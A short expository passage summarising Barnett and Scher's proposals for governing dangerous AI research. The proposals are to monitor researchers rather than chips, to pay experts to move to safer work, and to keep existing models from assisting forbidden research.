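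If ordinary computers became powerful enough, governments would have to watch people instead of chips. Barnett and Scher suggest paying experts to do safer work, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists, and developing ways to monitor researchers while respecting their privacy. Paying experts might work while only a few thousand people have the necessary skill. It would be much harder if AI systems could supply that skill to anyone, so Barnett and Scher also ask how to stop existing models from helping with forbidden research.
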